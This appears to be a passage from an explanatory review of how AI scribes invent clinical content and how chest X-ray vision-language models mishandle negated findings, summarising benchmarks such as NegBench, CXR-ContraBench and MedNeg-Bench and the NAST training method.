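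*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the study by Asgari and colleagues that gives the best estimate of the overall rate of invented content. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found invented content in 1.47%. They judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 40-sentence note would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. The 1.47% covers every kind of invention, so the rate for invented denials alone is lower, possibly much lower.

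Omissions were more than twice as common, at 3.45% of sentences. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also describes omissions as the most common error in other studies. In that paper's trial, clinicians who checked random notes found that both kinds of error were infrequent. An invented denial is usually more harmful than an omitted one because it makes a disease look less likely than it is.

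Programs that summarize existing notes can also reverse a finding. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes one summary that reported an abnormal pelvic CT scan as normal and another that reported a negative eye-movement examination as positive. A doctor who has the original note can catch these polarity errors.

*Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, warns that they can document examinations that never took place. These are harder to catch than invented denials. Software could check a patient's denial by searching the transcript for the question and answer, much as Vera Zúñiga's program required a quotation for every finding. But a doctor may press on a patient's abdomen without saying anything. The transcript then looks the same whether the abdomen was not tender or never examined, so the scribe has no basis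 for writing "no tenderness" unless the doctor says so.

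## Negated findings in chest X-ray models

A model that reads chest X-rays can check "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) against the image, whereas an AI scribe has only the conversation. Yet many vision-language models, which take images and text together, do much worse on negative statements than on positive ones.

### What radiology reports give a model to learn from

Negative findings are frequent in radiology reports, according to *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022), which gives the example "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax." (A pneumothorax is air leaked between the lung and the chest wall.) *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) also calls negative comments common practice, based on counts from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports.

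Software can label the negation in a sentence like "No effusion" fairly reliably, but matching the sentence to an image is harder. An effusion appears on an X-ray as a pale area in a particular place, while "no effusion" is true of many different images, including ones that show pneumonia, a broken rib or a pacemaker.

Radiologists also leave out many normal findings. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a program that adds omitted normal findings to MIMIC-CXR reports. It changed 58.8% of the reports and added "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" to 19.6%. If those additions are right, the original reports often pair an X-ray without an effusion with text that never mentions one. A model trained on such pairs learns little from them about what "no effusion" looks like.

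### Why "effusion" and "no effusion" end up close together

Many of these models follow the design of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One part of CLIP, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Training then makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. For image i in a batch of image-caption pairs,

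P(caption k given image i) = exp(s(i, k) / t) / sum over all captions j in the batch of exp(s(i, j) / t)

where s is the cosine similarity and t is a constant that the model learns. Training raises this probability for the matching caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

If a batch has four X-rays captioned "pleural effusion", "enlarged heart", "rib fracture" and "no pneumothorax", the model can match most of them from the nouns alone. Reading "no pneumothorax" as "pneumothorax" has little effect on its matching unless another image in the batch shows a pneumothorax. Ko and Park (2025) note in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* that captions in general collections rarely contain negations, so these collections offer few chances to correct the mistake.

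In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 captions affirming each object and 24 denying it, then compared the numbers that different text encoders assigned to them. In CLIP the two groups overlapped, so "a dog" and "no dog" had almost the same numbers. ConCLIP, a version trained on negated captions, separated affirmed from denied objects but gave all the denials nearly the same numbers, so it could hardly tell "no dog" from "no cat". An encoder trained only on text distinguished both between objects and between affirmation and denial. Text encoders can therefore represent negation, but CLIP's training does not make them do so.

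### NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues also built NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model searches for an image that fits a description such as "a beach with no people", and succeeds if that image is among its first five results. Adding a negated statement to descriptions of everyday photographs lowered CLIP's success rate from 54.8% to 48.0%.

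In the other task, the model chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny. Guessing would score 25%, and the best standard CLIP-type model scored 39%. Larger versions did no better. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption affirmed something, but only 3% when it denied something.

A model that ignored the word "not" would produce this pattern. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". Without the "not", the wrong caption fits the photograph better, so the model would consistently pick it rather than choosing at random.

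Alhamoud and colleagues tested the medical models BioMedCLIP and CONCH on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labeled for 14 findings. A control question asked whether an image showed lung opacity (a hazy or white area) or atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung). The negation question asked whether the image did or did not show lung opacity. Performance on the negation question was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. The comparison is rough because telling two findings apart is a different visual task from detecting one. CONCH was also designed for microscope slides, not X-rays.

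Training on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised CLIP's score on the four-caption task from 39.2% to 54.4%. Training on the same images with their original captions lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions.

### CXR-ContraBench: choosing between "X" and "no X"

CLIP can only score how well a caption fits an image. Models such as GPT-4o and MedGemma, Google's medical model, write answers to questions. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-ContraBench*, tested how such models handle answer options that contain a negation. A sample item shows an X-ray with consolidation, an area where fluid or pus has filled the lung tissue:

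Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?

- Consolidation
- No consolidation
- Atelectasis

The correct answer is "Consolidation", so a model that answers "No consolidation" states the opposite of what the X-ray shows. Fang and colleagues use the term negated-option attraction for a model's tendency to choose the negated option even when it conflicts with the image and the question.

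A second type of item asks for the name of an absent finding. If the patient has no edema (fluid in the lungs), the correct answer is "Edema", and the benchmark counts "No edema" as a contradiction.

Fang and colleagues built 235 presence questions and 507 absence questions from CheXpert labels. They built another 359 absence questions from the reports in OpenI, a smaller public collection. In the table, "no X" stands for the negated option.

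| Model | CheXpert presence: correct | Chose "no X" | CheXpert absence: correct | Chose "no X" | OpenI absence: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49% | 65% | 24.06% | 69% | 70.47% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.91% | 45% | 31.16% | 66% | 15.32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.21% | 65% | 0.39% | 99% | 12.53% |
| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 11% | 2.17% | 93% | 16.16% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 74.04% | 0% | 67.06% | 8% | 49.03% |

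The presence results held in another, larger set of 135,754 questions from CheXpert's training data, where MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL again chose the negated option more than 62% of the time.

MedGemma-4B's accuracy on presence questions fell from 31% to 8% when the negated option was worded "No evidence of X", a phrase radiologists often use. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the question concerned presence or absence raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy to 43% and Qwen2.5-VL's to 54%, but it increased LLaVA-Med's contradictions on the CheXpert absence questions from 42 to 446.

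### What a score below chance means

GPT-4o got 11 of the 507 CheXpert absence questions right, or about 2%. A model that didn't understand the questions and guessed would get about 33% with three options or 25% with four, so GPT-4o must have favored a particular wrong answer. It chose the negated option 470 times.

On an absence question, however, the negated option is a true statement about the X-ray. A person who answers "No edema" when asked which finding is absent has probably read the image correctly but misunderstood the expected form of the answer. GPT-4o's answers fit that explanation, since it chose the negated option for 93% of the absent findings but only 11% of the present ones. If both "Edema" and "No edema" counted as correct, its score would be 95%. But the question's wording changed along with the image, so GPT-4o may have just paired the word "absent" with "no".

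MedGemma-4B chose the negated option at almost the same rate whether the finding was present (65%) or absent (69%), so its choice seems to have depended little on the image or the question. This fault is more serious because the model made false statements about patients on the presence questions.

Scores changed greatly with the prompt, even when the X-ray stayed the same. Adding an instruction about presence and absence raised GPT-4o's score on the CheXpert absence questions from 2% to 57% but lowered MedGemma-4B's from 24% to 12%. Shuffling the answer options raised MedGemma-4B's score to 47%.

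The two sizes of MedGemma also show how unstable these scores are. The larger model did better on both sets of CheXpert questions, yet on OpenI it scored 15% against the smaller model's 70%. It chose the negated option on 199 of the 359 OpenI questions, compared with 79 for the smaller one, and made 105 other errors, about 24 of them because the scoring software could not read its output. It is unclear why the larger model did so badly on OpenI, but using a larger model evidently does not always prevent the problem.

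### QCCV-Neg: a checking step without a model

Fang and colleagues also wrote a small program, QCCV-Neg, that corrects a model's answer after the fact. It acts only when four conditions hold:

1. Exactly one answer option contains a negation.
2. The model chose that option.
3. The question clearly asks about either presence or absence.
4. The program can identify a single replacement without ambiguity.

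It then replaces "No consolidation" with "Consolidation". This raised MedGemma-4B's score on the presence questions from 31.5% to 96.6% and GPT-4o's score on the CheXpert absence questions from 2.2% to 94.9%.

The program never uses the X-ray. It works because the correct answer to the CheXpert questions is always the finding that appears both with and without "no". A rule that always picked that finding would get every question right without any model. The 96.6% therefore doesn't measure how well MedGemma reads X-rays. In a hospital, "No consolidation" may be the best answer to a badly worded question about a normal X-ray, and the same replacement would make that answer false.

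Fang and colleagues warn that these gains do not show that a model is ready for clinical use. On ReXVQA, a broader set of chest X-ray questions, the program changed only 17 of 5,000 answers and raised MedGemma's accuracy from 82.4% to 82.7%. The researchers also warn that MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 100% after training on 4,000 questions in the same format, may only have learned to avoid options that begin with "No".

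The gains were smaller on OpenI, where MedGemma-27B's score rose from 15.3% to 52.4%, compared with 31.2% to 97.2% on the CheXpert absence questions. One reason is that the program can correct an answer only when the model has chosen the negated option. Even if all 199 replacements had been right, the OpenI score would have been 71%.

The replacements were also often wrong. About 133 of the 199 became correct answers, compared with all 335 on CheXpert. The way the program chose replacements is a more likely cause than unreadable outputs, which Fang and colleagues suggest limited the gain. An unreadable output cannot be one of the 199 contradictions. On absence questions, the original version took the option in a fixed position. When the researchers shuffled the CheXpert options, that version raised MedGemma-4B to only 84%, while a version that matched the finding by name reached 97%. Matching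 by name might help on OpenI too.

### MedNeg-Bench: the same meaning with and without "no"

A low score on a negated question could mean that the model misread the "no" or that it could not see the finding. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, tried to separate the two by asking about each X-ray twice. Their benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, has 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions based on MIMIC-CXR images. Each option describes three conditions as present or absent. In one version of the question, the absences contain a negation, and in the other they do not:

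| Negated | Affirmative |
|---|---|
| No cardiomegaly | Normal heart size |
| No pleural effusion | Sharp costophrenic angles |
| No pneumothorax | Fully expanded lungs |

Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. The costophrenic angles are the lower outer corners of the lungs, which look blunt when fluid collects there. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and then replaced the negated phrases. Two radiologists helped choose the replacements and reviewed the questions. In a separate check of 100 questions, a medically trained reviewer found 95 fully consistent with the labels.

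Seven medical models of the CLIP type all did worse on the negated versions. A likely reason is that all four negated options name the same three conditions and differ only in which ones they deny, so a model that ignores "no" can barely tell them apart. The affirmative version uses different words for presence and absence, such as "cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size".

The paired phrases do not always mean the same thing. The benchmark replaces "no consolidation" with "clear lung parenchyma" (clear lung tissue), but a patient without consolidation can have another disease that clouds the lungs. Mismatches like this should make the affirmative versions harder, so they probably don't explain why the models did better on those versions.

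One of the seven models, MedCLIP, was trained on medical images and reports, which contain many more negations than ordinary captions do. It still had difficulty with negation, which supports the argument in *Bi-MCQ* (2026) that the problem comes not only from a shortage of negated examples but also from how these models compare images with text.

### NAST: training the layers that process negation

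Abbasi and colleagues then trained CLIP to handle negation better. They built nearly a million image-text pairs from records of each patient's conditions, including the location and severity of each condition. Each false caption changes one detail of a true one. For a small pneumothorax on the left, a false caption might describe a large one or none.

Their training method, NAST, changes only the text encoder. It adds small trainable components to the encoder's attention layers and leaves the original weights and the whole image encoder as they were. It also trains some layers more than others, depending on how much each contributes to processing negation. To measure this, the researchers give the model an X-ray with a correct caption, such as "There is no edema", and an opposite one, "There is severe edema". They rerun the correct caption with one layer's internal numbers at one word position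 replaced by those from the opposite caption. Then

effect = (score for correct caption − score after replacement) / (score for correct caption − score for opposite caption)

If the correct caption scores 0.30, the opposite one 0.20 and the altered run 0.24, the effect is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. A large effect means the layer carries much of the information about negation. The researchers average the effects for each layer, rescale the averages from 0 to 1, and multiply each layer's training signal by the square root of its rescaled average. The first four layers had the largest effects.

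The difference in accuracy between affirmative and negated questions on MedNeg-Bench fell from 15.4 percentage points to 2.8. On a separate task, choosing the one true caption among five to seven, CLIP's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 55.6%. Its accuracy on captions without negation also rose, from 46.2% to 59.8%.

The new training data probably account for most of the gain. The NegBench model, trained on general photographs, scored 48.7% on the same task. When Abbasi and colleagues retrained it on their medical captions, under conditions matched with NAST, it scored 52.1%, compared with 54.3% for NAST. Adjusting the training of each layer therefore added only about 2 points. The method needs detailed labels and many generated captions, but a single consumer graphics card can handle the training. Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on CLIP-type models, so it may not help models that write their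 answers, such as GPT-4o.

### Vision, language or answer format?

The way CLIP-type models handle language is clearly part of the problem. NAST improved their answers without changing the image encoder, so the encoder must already have been supplying useful information that the text side failed to match.

The causes of error are harder to separate in models that write their answers. Fang and colleagues repeated 210 of the presence questions without the negated option, offering the correct finding and two absent ones. Accuracy rose from 30% to 57% for MedGemma-4B, from 51% to 61% for MedGemma-27B and from 30% to 46% for Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 62% to 46% for GPT-4o. The negated option had caused many of the first three models' errors, but all four models still got at least 39% of the questions wrong without it.

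Some of those errors come from poor use of the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then repeated each question with a different X-ray. When the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding, every correct answer should have changed. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the vision-language models, changed only 54% of them. When the label stayed the same, it still changed 22%, although none should have changed.

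On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50–73%. The four systems that made real use of the image reported a finding in 40–49% of the cases where it was absent. One of the four was an image classifier with no language model, so trouble with the word "no" cannot explain its false positives.

Lotfinia and colleagues also found that LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of which X-ray it received. That casts doubt on LLaVA-Med's result in CXR-ContraBench, where it had the highest score on the presence questions and never chose "no X". If the versions in the two studies behave alike, its high score may reflect a tendency to give affirmative answers.

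A more direct test would be to give the same model both the question "Is there consolidation?" and the multiple-choice item for the same X-ray. A model that answers "yes" to the question and then chooses "No consolidation" has a problem with wording or format. If it answers "no" to the question, it probably did not detect the finding.

Newer commercial models still make errors about absent findings. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on 856 chest X-rays. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.1 had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.2%. Gemini 3 Flash, which usually answered "yes", scored 52.7%, close to the 50% a model would get by always answering "yes".

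Across all three prompts, software flagged errors in 54% of GPT-5.1's responses to X-rays with no labeled abnormality, and in 89% of Gemini's. One prompt asked for a differential diagnosis, which invites speculation even about a normal image. The labels come from radiologists' reports, so a real finding that the radiologist left out would count as invented. Wang and Li did not offer negated answer options, so their results don't show whether these models share GPT-4o's preference for "no X" answers.
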